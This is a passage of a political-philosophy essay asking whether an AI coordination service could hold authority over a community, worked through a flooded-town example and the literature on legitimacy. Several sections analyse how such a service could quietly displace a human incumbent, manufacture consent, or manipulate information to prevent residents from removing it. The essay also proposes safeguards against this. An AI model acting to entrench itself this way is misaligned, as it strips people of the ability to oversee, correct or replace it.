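4. Therefore, an AI system could presumptively have authority over a community.

Premise 1 is Finnis's principle of 1980, with the word "presumptively" covering his exceptions for bad motives, wrongful means and existing constitutions. Premise 2 is an observation about his wording, and premise 3 is a prediction. Nobody appears to have published the three together. The closest text is *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which discusses whether a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, could have the right to govern. It cites Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of supposing that whoever knows better is therefore in charge, and Viehoff's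 similar argument against rule by experts. Both are good replies to the view that a system should rule because it is wise, but they don't affect premise 1, which would give authority to a system no wiser than the residents as long as they all did what it said.

Some writers think something like premise 3 has already come true. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) call certain AI systems "de facto centers of power" that coordinate behaviour on a large scale. They propose treating such systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises, because of what the systems do, without assuming they are persons. Their examples include screening job applicants, deciding on loans and coordinating logistics. Most of these have little to do with the ability Finnis had in mind. Software that turns down a loan affects the applicant, but it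 doesn't lead him to do something because he expects others to do it too.

An AI system could solve a coordination problem without directing anyone. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes authority from coercive power with the example of a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed. The car doesn't command its passenger to go slower, because it leaves him no choice. Questions of authority arise only when an AI system issues commands or makes claims on people. If an AI system drove every car in the flooded town north, all the residents would get out without having followed an instruction. Premise 3 therefore requires a system that leaves the driving to people and still gets them to go the same way.

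### The only one able, or the best?

In its most alarming form, the argument gives authority to whichever system coordinates best. Finnis wrote "can", not "can best", although Raz said that the law on barbecues has authority because it can "best" arrange matters. Premise 1 might mean that authority goes to the only agent able to settle a problem, to any agent able enough to settle it, or to an agent more able than the incumbent, the one people already follow. The table applies each reading to the flooded town, where the incumbent is the mayor with her sirens.

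| Who has authority? | Only the service works | Sirens and service work equally well | Both work, but the service is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only agent able | The service | Neither | Neither |
| Any agent able enough | The service | Both qualify | Both qualify |
| An agent abler than the incumbent | The service | The mayor | The service |

All three readings favour the service in the original case, where nobody else can reach the residents. They differ once the sirens work. If authority requires being the only one able to coordinate the residents, repairing the sirens ends the service's authority, and the town needs some other reason to follow the mayor, such as the law. If being able to coordinate them is enough, the service and the mayor both qualify, and Green's difficulty about several candidates returns. Being faster doesn't help the service on either of these readings. Only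 on the third reading, which compares a candidate with the incumbent, can the service take authority from the mayor by performing better, and an even better system could then take it from the service.

That comparison has some appeal. If the good that coordination does justifies authority, it seems odd to leave authority with someone who does less good. But changing coordinators makes coordination worse for a while, because some people listen to the old one and some to the new. Suppose the sirens empty the town in 60 minutes. A new service could do it in 50, but in the first flood after it arrives, residents divide between the two and the evacuation takes 120. Three floods later, another service appears that needs only 40 minutes, and three floods after that, one that needs 30. Each time, the first evacuation after the change again takes 120 minutes. Over nine floods, a town that always moved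 to the better service would take 600 minutes in total to evacuate, compared with 540 if it had kept its sirens.

If the town stayed with the last service, it would make up the lost hour in two more floods, so changing coordinators can still be worthwhile. Whether it is depends on how much better the new coordinator is and how long people will keep it. Anyone who bases authority on the benefits of coordination also has to count what is lost in each switch, and so has no reason to hand authority to each better coordinator in turn.

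People's settled expectations also count against the new service. It can empty the town in 50 minutes only if everyone follows it. While residents still expect one another to listen for the sirens, a message naming the other road would split them between the two roads, so the service can "in fact" coordinate them less well that evening than the mayor can. It becomes the better coordinator only after people have switched to it. Finnis's criterion therefore gives nobody a reason to leave an incumbent for a rival that would be better if everyone switched. Raz's test doesn't provide a reason either, because it compares following an authority with acting on one's own judgment, not with following a different authority.

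### How an incumbent could lose its place

The disruption of switching protects the mayor against a rival that contradicts her, but a rival that agrees with her can replace her without causing any. Suppose the service spends its first few years repeating whatever the sirens have announced. Residents get the same instructions sooner and more clearly on their phones, so they start checking their phones first. Later the service begins to forecast which road the mayor will choose. When it forecasts the North road, she announces that road because she knows people have already planned for it. Residents come to rely on the service without ever receiving conflicting instructions, and they follow it when it finally disagrees with the mayor.

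*AI Power at Tempo* (2026) describes a similar shift inside organisations. As AI becomes part of their infrastructure, power moves from the moment of formal decision to the systems that determine what people see, what gets priority and what happens by default. In the example, the mayor still makes the formal decision, but all she can usefully do is confirm a plan that people are already carrying out.

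The mayor does start with an advantage in credibility. *AI as Strategist* (Gans 2025) builds on a theory by the economist Eric van den Steen in which a strategist announces a few choices so that other people can fit theirs around them. People are more likely to rely on an announcement if the strategist controls the choices it concerns. Residents have a reason to believe the mayor when she says that everyone will go north, because she can send police to close the South road and a company with no police can't.

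Gans's model also suggests how this advantage could shrink. A strategist without control can only offer advice, and control adds less as the decision-maker becomes more likely to follow that advice. In one of his examples, managers planning a supply chain follow an AI strategist 85 per cent of the time and a human one 70 per cent of the time. Without control, the AI therefore loses 15 per cent of the value of better coordination and the human loses 30 per cent. For a decision about entering a new market, Gans supposes that managers follow the AI 40 per cent of the time and the human 80 per cent, so the AI needs control more in that case. He chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and he calls the paper a thought experiment. Gans adds in the abstract of a revised version that transparent AI systems can guide people through influence, while opaque ones need formal control to make use of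 their expertise.

If this is right, an AI system that people reliably follow hardly needs a formal right to direct them. The mayor could keep all her legal powers and still lose the ability on which Finnis's principle bases authority. Whether she has lost it depends on what residents would do if the sirens and the phones sent them to different roads. She could find out by testing this in a dry-weather drill. If the residents followed the sirens, the drill would also give them a reason to expect one another to do so in a flood. Without such a test, the service might take the mayor's place without anyone having an obvious occasion to object or being able to say afterwards in which year it happened.

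### Reach without knowledge

A coordinator need not be clever, and a well-kept list of phone numbers could have done the flood service's job. Gans's model helps to explain why such a coordinator can still be valuable. A strategist may improve how well different people's decisions fit together while being worse at improving any single decision.

Gans gives the example of a retail chain that has to choose its markets, store format and products. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ideal store format is worth 10 and the manager responsible has a 60 per cent chance of finding it, so looking for it is worth 6 on average. A format that fits the chosen markets is worth 8, even if it isn't ideal in itself, but the manager mistakenly looks for the ideal one. A strategist with only a 50 per cent chance of finding the ideal format can still add 2 by getting the manager to choose one that fits the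 markets.

This supports premise 2, since it shows that a coordinator can do some good without knowing more than the people it directs. It gives less support to premise 3, because Gans assumes that people who want to coordinate will manage it, and sets aside how they settle on one pattern when several would do. Schelling asked how they settle on one, which is the important question when either road is adequate. Gans also assumes the probability that people follow the AI, so his model can't explain why a whole town would converge on one service.

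Reach matters much less when the question is what to believe. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks when people should accept an AI system's output over the judgment of human experts. He thinks they should treat the output as one reason among others, though usually a weighty one. He rejects the view that a reliable system's output should replace a user's own reasons for a belief, much the way Raz thought an authority's directive replaces some of a person's reasons for action. The argument for that view is that if the system is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate. Lange disagrees partly because the system may have missed something and its users may not notice when it fails.

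On Lange's account, users should normally defer to a system that has earned it, but should hold back or reconsider if the question is outside the system's validated field, if the system shows bias or makes repeated errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees with it, or if users have evidence that it probably did not consider.

These are sensible reasons to stop believing the flood service, but not necessarily to stop following it. The engineer who worked out that the South road was faster had good reason to follow the service despite having good reason not to believe it. People can also suspend belief until they know more, but a resident who delays choosing a road stays in the flood while she waits.

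Lange's account applies to Sam's belief about where Nora is going. But for that belief, Sam needs to know only how many people the service reaches and whether they follow it, and he can be right about both while thinking its judgment is poor.

An AI system could therefore become an effective coordinator long before people had good reason to trust it as an expert. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the conditions for expert standing, such as sustained accuracy and some way for users to detect failures. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* raises a related doubt about whether Raz's account could support rule by a superintelligence. On its reading, Raz's thesis applies only where people can judge an authority's performance for themselves, which might be impossible if the authority were far more capable than they are. This is a smaller obstacle for a coordinator that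 has only reach, because residents can see whether everyone left by the same road. They still can't see how the plans the coordinator rejected would have turned out.

### Whose authority would it be?

If people have to follow the flood service, the authority might belong to the AI system, to the company that runs it, or to a government that uses it. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can have authority over a person. They point out that authority may require the capacity for moral responsibility, which AI systems arguably lack. If it does, people might follow an AI system's orders, but those orders wouldn't oblige them to do anything, just as a child's orders don't oblige her older siblings.

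The comparison works less well when the siblings need to coordinate. If they are losing one another in a crowded station and only the child's voice carries, they should meet where she tells them to, just as the crowd should follow Foghorn's plan. Her instruction gives them a reason to go there even if she isn't morally responsible.

Earp and colleagues also ask whether people will treat an AI system as having authority, regardless of whether it actually has any. They imagine an AI teacher that explains things well, notices when its pupils are confused and tells them to hand in their homework. The pupils might come to feel that they ought to obey it, and not just because it represents the school. But every such system has a provider, which may have more control than the public realises, and the people operating the system can take more than their share of the blame when it fails. The pupils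 might therefore recognise that someone is directing them but misidentify who it is.

Suppose the company replaces the AI model behind the flood service overnight and tells nobody. The next evening, residents will probably still do as the app says. If the old model sent them instructions from an unknown number, they would probably ignore them. On a coordination account, the company seems to have a better claim to authority than the model, because residents expect one another to follow the app and the company controls it. The mayor's office is similar in that people heed the sirens whoever won the last election, but the town has rules about who may sound them.

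Other writers also focus on the people behind the systems. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) gives that name to systems that people use to exercise power over us. In *Lecture I* (2024), he asks on what basis AI companies can consider themselves democratically authorised to develop such disruptive technology. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes how companies might direct AI agents to enforce only the laws that suit their business, and how authoritarian governments might use them to stifle dissent. In both cases, people remain in control, as the mayor does when the flood service only passes on her decision.

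The system has a stronger claim if nobody controls its choices. Suppose the company can switch the service off, but can't predict which road it will name or change the message in time. It is hard to call the company the coordinator, because it couldn't have settled the matter by itself. Peter Kahl argues that AI systems can exercise authority without having intentions or consciousness. He says a system acquires "governance-relevant authority" when someone has delegated discretion to it, it persists over time, it is embedded in infrastructure, and the people it affects can't leave. The flood service doesn't meet these conditions on its first evening, because nobody has delegated anything to it. It might meet all of them if the town let it run the timetable for ten years.

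Kahl's conditions describe how a system comes to structure what people do, but that is not enough to show that people have a duty to obey it. He also places responsibility on the design and maintenance of the arrangements that give the system its role, so people still bear responsibility. Finnis also ties ruling to responsibility. If the system can't have duties, it can't have that responsibility, so premise 2 fits the wording of his principle better than his reasons for it.

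### Several services at once

Suppose instead that the town has several AI services, each of which reaches only its own subscribers and picks one of the two roads at random. Two services will pick the same road half the time, three a quarter of the time, and five one time in sixteen. Each can get all its own subscribers onto one road, but traffic will still jam at the junction whenever the services pick different roads. None can settle the town's problem alone, so none meets Finnis's criterion.

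Residents then have another coordination problem, because they need to agree on which service to follow. They might follow whichever has the most subscribers. If three services had 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the town, everyone would follow the one with 40, and the next year most new residents would presumably subscribe to it. A small early lead could turn into a monopoly, even if the leading service was no better than the others.

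The services could also agree on a road before announcing anything. They might not need to communicate if they all ran on the same underlying model and it tended to pick the same road. Residents would think they were following different services, while the model's developer had more influence over the town than any of those services. It would be simpler for the town to designate one service in advance. Everyone, subscriber or not, would then follow it because the town had chosen it. Under premise 2, a coordinator need not be appointed, but when several are equally able, an appointment may be what makes one of them effective.

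Competition might not protect residents from a service that treated them badly, because nobody gains by switching services alone. A resident who deletes the leading app because it favours its owner's petrol station only loses track of where everyone else is going. Residents would have to switch together, and they would need some other way of coordinating to do that.

### What the argument establishes

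The argument is most convincing in an emergency where an AI system is the only thing that can reach everyone. Premise 3 then requires little more than a reliable messaging service. If premise 1 is also true, the service has presumptive authority over the choice of road that evening, until someone else can do the job. A resident who drove south would need a better reason than that the service was a machine or that nobody had appointed it. But the conclusion doesn't extend to governing the town, because people might accept the service's choice of road without accepting its decision about whose field to flood.

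People's compliance with the service can't by itself settle whether it has authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary political philosophers treat the normative idea of authority as more basic than de facto authority. On that approach, we need to understand what a right to direct people would be before we can say what it is for people to generally obey an authority. Finnis, too, relies on the value of coordination as well as on people's compliance.

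In a doctoral thesis on political authority, Adamo (2023) doubts that even the value of coordination is enough to make authority legitimate. Adamo discusses the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro's point that states coordinate people through plans. Social order may require such planning, and states may be capable of it, but it doesn't follow that they may legitimately do it, because planning for people seems to limit their autonomy. Finnis could reply that he claims only a presumption of authority, which a serious enough loss of autonomy might defeat.

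In practice, the two views differ over who has to make the case. On Finnis's principle, an effective coordinator has authority unless something counts against it, such as a corrupt motive. On Adamo's view, someone has to explain why the coordinator's planning is legitimate before it has authority. This difference may matter little for a government whose conduct is well known, but it matters a lot for an AI service that residents can't inspect, because they would struggle to show that the service had chosen the North road for a bad reason. Presuming that effective coordinators have authority would therefore favour the ones that disclosed least.

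## 2022 to 2026: Legitimacy and accountability as conditions on an AI coordinator

Some writers on AI start from a presumption against coordinators, which would give coordinators a reason to disclose more. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same in return. Lazar thinks such power is objectionable until it is justified, even if its holder is kind, because it exposes people to a risk of wrongful interference, ranks some people above others, and leaves a community living on terms it didn't set.

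On Lazar's view, a full justification of power has to show what the power is for, how its holder uses it and who has the right to use it. Lazar calls these three parts substantive justification, procedural legitimacy and proper authority. The terms are narrower here than is usual in legal philosophy. "Legitimacy" means keeping within the limits on a power, and "authority" means having the right to exercise it, so an official could have one without the other.

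### What a good plan leaves unanswered

If the flood service gets everyone out alive, that answers the question of what its power is for. Lazar accepts that a good enough end can make it permissible to use power that nobody authorised. But the objections to that power remain, and the end excuses its use only if no less objectionable means would have done about as well. That excuse is good on the first night, when the alternative is a jam at the junction, but much weaker the following spring if the town hall could have repaired its sirens over the winter and didn't.

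The question of how power is exercised covers most of what people expect from a court or a public office. The holder of a power should have no more of it than the job requires. She should follow rules people can learn in advance, treat similar cases alike, and let anyone she decides against see and answer the evidence. People must also be able to challenge her decisions and eventually replace her. The flood service offers residents none of these protections on its first evening.

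Lazar denies that competence gives anyone the right to govern, even when combined with good procedures. He thinks a community has to authorise its rulers through democratic processes. If he is right, the argument for AI authority fails at its first premise, that whoever can settle a community's coordination problems presumptively has authority over it. But Lazar says he is assuming this view, so it need not persuade anyone who accepts Finnis's principle. His better argument is that authorisation remedies some of the harm that power does, because residents who appointed the service and can dismiss it have some control over it.

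In his work on "automatic authorities", Lazar describes a real case like the flood. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps could warn people that they had been near someone infected, but the apps worked properly only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not help officials tracing contacts by hand. Lazar finds it very counterintuitive that the companies, rather than public health authorities, had the authority to make that choice. A defender of Finnis could agree, because governments were still functioning and the two designs were not like two equally good roads. But a defender who agrees must accept that the companies did not gain a right to decide how the apps should work by being the only ones able to make them work.

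Lazar concedes to coordination accounts that disinformation, financial speculation and many other problems online come from malicious people or failures of coordination, and that only a central authority can deal with them. He expects that if companies don't do this, nobody else will in the near future. He thinks this helps to show what the companies' power is for, but leaves open how they should use it and whether they should have it.

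### Explaining a decision to the people it binds

Lazar adds a publicity requirement. Someone who governs in high-stakes matters has legitimacy and authority only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out that she has both. They can't hold her to her rules if they can't tell whether she is breaking them. Lazar also compares authorising a ruler to giving consent, since letting someone exercise power in secret is like agreeing to something without knowing what it is.

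In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to appoint 100 special litter constables at random. The computer notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop, and she has no way to prove that the town appointed her. Lazar thinks the town tried to give her authority and failed.

You may refuse, but it is less clear that she lacks authority. Suppose a technician recovers the list a week later and finds her name on it. It would be natural to say that she had authority all along and you couldn't have known. In that case, the example shows only that people need not obey an authority they can't identify. This weaker claim still matters for the flood service if anyone can send residents a message that looks like it came from the service.

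Lazar argues that people need to know which rules a system applied, what information it used, whether it would have treated a similar case the same way, and who authorised its use. He does not ask for a technical account of how an AI model works. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay welfare benefits. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied, and knowing that rule was enough to see what had gone wrong.

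A resident of the flooded town could ask whether the service would still have chosen the North road if its owner's petrol station had been on the South road. The operator could answer by rerunning the decision with only that fact changed. Lazar also wants decisions to be robust, so that a trivial change in the data wouldn't reverse them. That is sensible when a court is deciding on bail, but not when a service is choosing between two equally good roads, since a trivial difference may be the only basis for choosing. If the service picked a road at random because either would do, saying so would be a complete explanation.

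Lazar thinks that rulers owe these explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, and that being able to supply them on request is usually enough. So nobody has to give them while the water is rising, but the operator would still have to keep records that made it possible to give them later.

### Results, secrecy and human judgment

One objection is that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. For example, a patient would choose a treatment that works for unknown reasons over a worse one that doctors understand. Lazar replies that this choice is reasonable in medicine because researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. Often none of these conditions holds when people use AI to exercise power. If a judge detains a man because an algorithm predicted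 he would be rearrested, nobody will ever learn whether the prediction was right.

The flood service falls between the doctor and the algorithm. Its operator presumably wants the town evacuated, and everyone can see how long that took. But no trial has compared the two roads, and residents have only the operator's assurance that it had no other aim. Lazar also thinks good results would not be enough even if people could verify them, because people have reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator simply for being a dictator.

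Some critics say human decisions are opaque too, since people often make up their reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that an institution can explain its decisions without anyone knowing what an official was thinking. The mayor may not know exactly why she favoured the North road, but she can produce the forecast she used and the minutes of the meeting.

Secrecy can also be useful. If residents knew how the service decided which streets should leave first, some would claim to have an invalid in the house to get out sooner. Lazar suggests explaining such systems confidentially to elected representatives, as an army might explain its use of AI. Residents would then have to trust their councillors to understand the explanation and speak up if something was wrong.

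### What people accept and what they should accept

An explanation can make people more willing to accept a decision without making the decision any better. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) is about acceptance. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. Abiri argues that lawmakers can't decree this belief but can create conditions in which people are likely to form it.

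On Abiri's view, even a perfectly benevolent AI system could face a political crisis. Abiri's evidence is social media, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet left the public asking why a few companies should decide who gets heard. Abiri traces the problem to three causes. First, when people can't follow the reasons for a decision, it looks arbitrary to them even if it is correct. Second, when private companies write the rules for public debate, people see no political community behind those rules. Third, when government agencies automate their work, they can lose the hearings, records and stated reasons that made their power recognisably lawful. Abiri cites a report that examined AI use across 142 US federal departments and agencies, so this last problem is already widespread.

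Companies have tried to gain acceptance by imitating public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that works somewhat like a court, issuing reasoned opinions on the company's decisions about what people may post. Abiri thinks such a body can improve how Meta uses its power but cannot justify Meta having that power.

Abiri's remedies are integration, familiarity and contestation. Integration means making the rules for AI systems in institutions that people already expect to make rules, such as a legislature or a town council. Familiarity means publishing those rules in plain language and keeping them stable enough for people to learn. Contestation means giving people an impartial review of decisions, with deadlines and the power to correct mistakes. An appeal against the choice of road would be useless on the night of a flood, but the town could review the service every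 summer and change its rules before the next one.

A study of public opinion in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which Abiri cites, shows that people can accept authority that isn't justified. Respondents saw government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate when they had a legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. A badly run flood service might similarly gain acceptance through a well-designed rulebook. Abiri warns against this, calling it "legitimacy-washing".

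The danger is greater on a coordination account, because a coordinator's effectiveness depends largely on people accepting it. If effectiveness gives it authority, a company could acquire authority through good public relations. Lazar's standards don't allow this, since the company would still have to follow its rulebook and have a right to its position.

### One company's criteria

A developer can also try to train an AI system to recognise illegitimate power for itself. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models and is used in training them. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people who have a proper role in checking AI systems, for example when they tell it to stop. For now, Claude is asked to put this ahead of its broader ethical principles, even when it is confident that it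 is right.

The company also gives its own criteria for judging whether power is legitimate. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by methods widely recognised as fair, such as winning an election or building a better product, or by fraud, coercion or evading the law. It should also consider whether courts, elections, a free press or other checks can still constrain that power, and whether the person is acting openly or relying on concealment. The flood service would get a mixed result, because it became influential openly, by being useful, but no institution can check it on the night of the flood.

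These criteria do not include the ability to coordinate people. But they are one company's criteria, and other people may reasonably ask why that company should choose them. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) criticize developers for often selecting such principles with too little public input or scrutiny. They want AI systems to follow the law as a minimum, because in a democracy people ideally make laws through open and accountable processes. A Lawfare article likewise argues that Anthropic's openness about the document should not be mistaken for institutional legitimacy.

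*Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, by Meta's Oversight Board, says that Anthropic promises Claude will mean well but gives users no way to object if they are harmed. Abiri cites research on how dependence on Meta has limited the board's own independence. Abiri proposes keeping the idea of a constitution for AI but having the public adopt and amend it.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends. Even if it did, a coordinator's willingness to stop when told would protect the town only if the right person gave the instruction and the town had something else to follow. If the company that runs the flood service is the problem, residents may have to remove the service by refusing to use it.

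### Getting everyone to stop at once

No resident gains by leaving the flood service on her own, just as none gains by switching to a rival service alone, so removing a coordinator is itself a coordination problem.

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the enforcement of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among the citizens. A ruler can violate people's rights and stay in power as long as enough of them keep supporting him, and anyone who resists without the others suffers for it. But he will respect the limits on his power if he expects people to resist together when he crosses them. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing, because the ruler has his own reasons to observe them.

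The invented figures below show how this works in the flooded town. Two neighbourhoods, Hill and Quay, each get a benefit worth 8 a year from the service. The operator then introduces an unfair charge of 3 on each. Either can withdraw from the service in protest, at a cost of 1, but the operator will drop the charge only if both do.

| | Quay withdraws | Quay keeps following |
|---|---|---|
| **Hill withdraws** | Hill 7, Quay 7 | Hill 4, Quay 5 |
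| **Hill keeps following** | Hill 5, Quay 4 | Hill 5, Quay 5 |

Both would be better off if they withdrew together. But if each expects the other to keep following, neither gains by withdrawing. If p is Hill's estimate of the chance that Quay will withdraw, withdrawing is worth 4 + 3p to Hill and continuing to follow is worth 5. Hill should therefore withdraw only if p is more than a third.

This condition is fairly easy to meet with two neighbourhoods, but it gets harder as the number grows. Suppose there are ten and the operator will give way only if all of them withdraw. If each of the other nine is independently 80 per cent likely to withdraw, the chance that all nine will is 13 per cent, and Hill should stay. If each is 90 per cent likely, the chance is 39 per cent, which is just enough for Hill to withdraw. A town could therefore be unable to leave a service even if most of its people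 want to.

Weingast also stresses that citizens are in different positions, which makes the problem hard to solve without some central help. An operator could exploit this by charging only Quay and giving Hill a share of the money worth 1. Hill would then get 9 by staying, but only 7 by joining Quay in a successful withdrawal. It has a reason to help only if it expects to be charged next. Giving up 2 this year is worthwhile if it saves Hill from losing 3 every year after that, but Hill also has to believe that Quay would help it in turn.

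### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

People who are willing to act together also need to know when to act. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) study a market with one seller, two buyers and no police. The seller can save money by making a bad delivery, and the buyers can respond by boycotting him for one round. Each buyer has her own view of what counts as a bad delivery, and neither can predict the other's view.

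Suppose the price is 10, a proper delivery costs the seller 6, and he cares as much about the next round as about this one. Over two rounds, he earns 16 if he treats both buyers properly. Cheating one of them earns him 18 if only she boycotts him, but 14 if both do, so only the threat of a joint boycott deters him.

When a seller cheats one buyer, the other buyer has to join the boycott, so she has to know that the first was wronged. Hadfield and Weingast argue that an institution can solve this problem by giving everyone a shared, public way of classifying deliveries as wrongful or not. Each buyer must also think that the standard will protect her in future, so Hadfield and Weingast expect it to be general, stable and open to her own complaints. Joining a boycott also shows the others that she still thinks the arrangement is worth keeping up.

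In the flooded town, a rule that people should leave the service if it treats anyone unfairly would work poorly, because Hill and Quay would disagree about when it applied. It would be better for the rule to apply when the auditor finds that the operator has charged one neighbourhood more than another, since everyone would hear the finding at once and know what it meant.

The same reasoning applies to the officials a ruler depends on. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that widely known human rights laws can shape officials' expectations about whether their colleagues will carry out abuses when asked. An official may be more willing to refuse if he expects the others to refuse too.

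AI could weaken this check by doing the officials' work. In response, Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands that people have always needed to seize power illegitimately, and to refuse to help, as a soldier or an official might. This would be valuable if it worked, but copies of one model are likely to all refuse or all comply. Whoever trains the model could therefore change all their decisions at once, whereas officials would each have decided separately.

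### A coordinator that can prevent its own removal

Whoever controls the messages people hear can also affect their expectations about a boycott. Suppose Hill thinks there is an even chance that Quay will withdraw. Withdrawing is then worth 5.5 to Hill, and staying is worth 5. The service now truthfully tells everyone that three-quarters of the households in Quay opened the app that morning. Hill's estimate falls to 0.2, which lowers the value of withdrawing to 4.6, so Hill stays, even though the households in Quay may have opened the app to look for news of the boycott.

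The service could also refuse to carry the organisers' messages, or put them where few people would look. If the organisers chose 1 June for everyone to leave, it could advertise a public consultation on 1 July and tell anyone with concerns to wait until then. Some people would leave in June and others would wait, and each group might be too small to succeed. The service is a good coordinator because it can make one date stand out, and the same ability lets it make several dates compete.

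A rival channel of communication would help if it worked and people listened to it. But in a flood, a rival channel that directed people to the other road could split the town between the two roads. The residents could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the sirens will sound only if the service has failed or lost its mandate, and that people should follow the sirens if the two conflict. The town would have to test the sirens regularly so that everyone knew that everyone else could hear them.

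Fixed terms would help in a different way. If the service's mandate ends every June unless the council renews it, the people who want to keep it have to get the renewal through, and residents who want it gone don't have to pick a date or organise a boycott. June is a good time because the floods are over and the town has months to prepare a replacement. A fixed term would offer little protection without a replacement, since the council would probably renew any service the town couldn't do without.

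The town could also agree on a signal for withdrawing early, such as a court order or an auditor's published finding. The service shouldn't be able to produce, suppress or imitate the signal. A minor error shouldn't be enough to trigger it, because people might then abandon the service halfway through an evacuation. But if the auditor had to prove fraud, residents might put up with years of bad decisions.

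### Agreement that a coordinator helped to produce

Lazar doubts that users' agreement to a company's terms could give it the authority to govern, even with a much better consent process. When people share their data, they can reveal things about others who never agreed to it. Users' agreement also carries moral weight only if they had a reasonable alternative, and opting out of digital services usually means giving up a great deal.

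Refusing to follow a coordinator can become harder over time. In the first year, a resident who turns down the flood service can listen to the mayor instead. By the tenth year, most of her neighbours have stopped listening to the mayor, so if she refuses, she has to guess which road they will take. More people will agree in the tenth year than in the first, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they like the arrangement.

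An AI system could also influence what people want. Lazar cites evidence that people who write with the help of a language model that has political opinions can come to share some of them. Even a small effect could matter. If 10,000 voters were evenly split over whether to renew the service, changing the minds of one opponent in a hundred would produce a majority of 5,050 to 4,950, while leaving the other 9,950 votes unchanged.

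An AI coordinator might not have to change anyone's preferences to win their consent. Suppose 70 per cent of residents vote to keep the service, but only 40 per cent would want it if they knew that everyone would move to the sirens together. The other 30 per cent who voted for it did so because they expected their neighbours to keep using it. A coordinator that can shape those expectations can manufacture consent without persuading people that it is any good. The council could partly correct for this by also asking residents which system they would prefer if everyone else switched. Estlund's idea of normative consent doesn't protect against this problem, because on his view people can be bound whatever they answer.

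Still, mayors and newspapers also try to influence votes, and we don't consider every election worthless because of it. The worth of this vote depends on whether residents can hear the case against the service from someone it doesn't control, refuse it without being left on their own, and change their minds later. A secret ballot in July, with working sirens and no flood on the way, might give them a reasonable chance to do all three.

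### An AI system that met the conditions

Suppose the town does hold such a ballot, and the residents vote to let the service choose the evacuation route for a year. The council publishes the rules the service must follow. The service has to keep a record of its decisions, which an auditor checks after each flood, and the sirens override the service. Its mandate ends in June unless the council renews it.

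Lazar's questions could be answered fairly well for this service. Its purpose is to get people out safely, it works under public rules that others enforce, and the people it directs have authorised it. Running on an AI model with billions of parameters would not disqualify it, because residents could learn what they needed to know from the rules and the record. Someone who thinks an authority must itself be capable of responsibility would still object, but might accept the service and its operator together.

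A radio station could have coordinated the town too, but the town voted for the service. This counts against a reply that a defender of the coordination account could give, that the service has authority because it can coordinate the town, and that the ballot and the audits only guard against misconduct. The service's authority is also limited, as an appointed officer's would be, so it can name the road but has no claim to set school hours merely because it would be good at that too.

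A system could have authority of its own even if people can easily remove it. On Lazar's account, a machine exercises power itself, rather than serving as a tool, only if it is outside other people's effective control. But being able to dismiss someone later is different from controlling what she decides now. A mayor whom voters can remove still has the authority to close a road while she is in office. The service could be in a similar position if the council let it choose the route and stepped in only when something went wrong.

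These conditions limit the authority an AI system could have but don't rule it out. Many governments also meet them poorly. Lazar treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree, so an AI coordinator should be compared with whatever the town would have otherwise. If the mayor had cancelled elections and jailed the auditor, residents might owe her less obedience than they would owe an AI service they had voted for and could dismiss.
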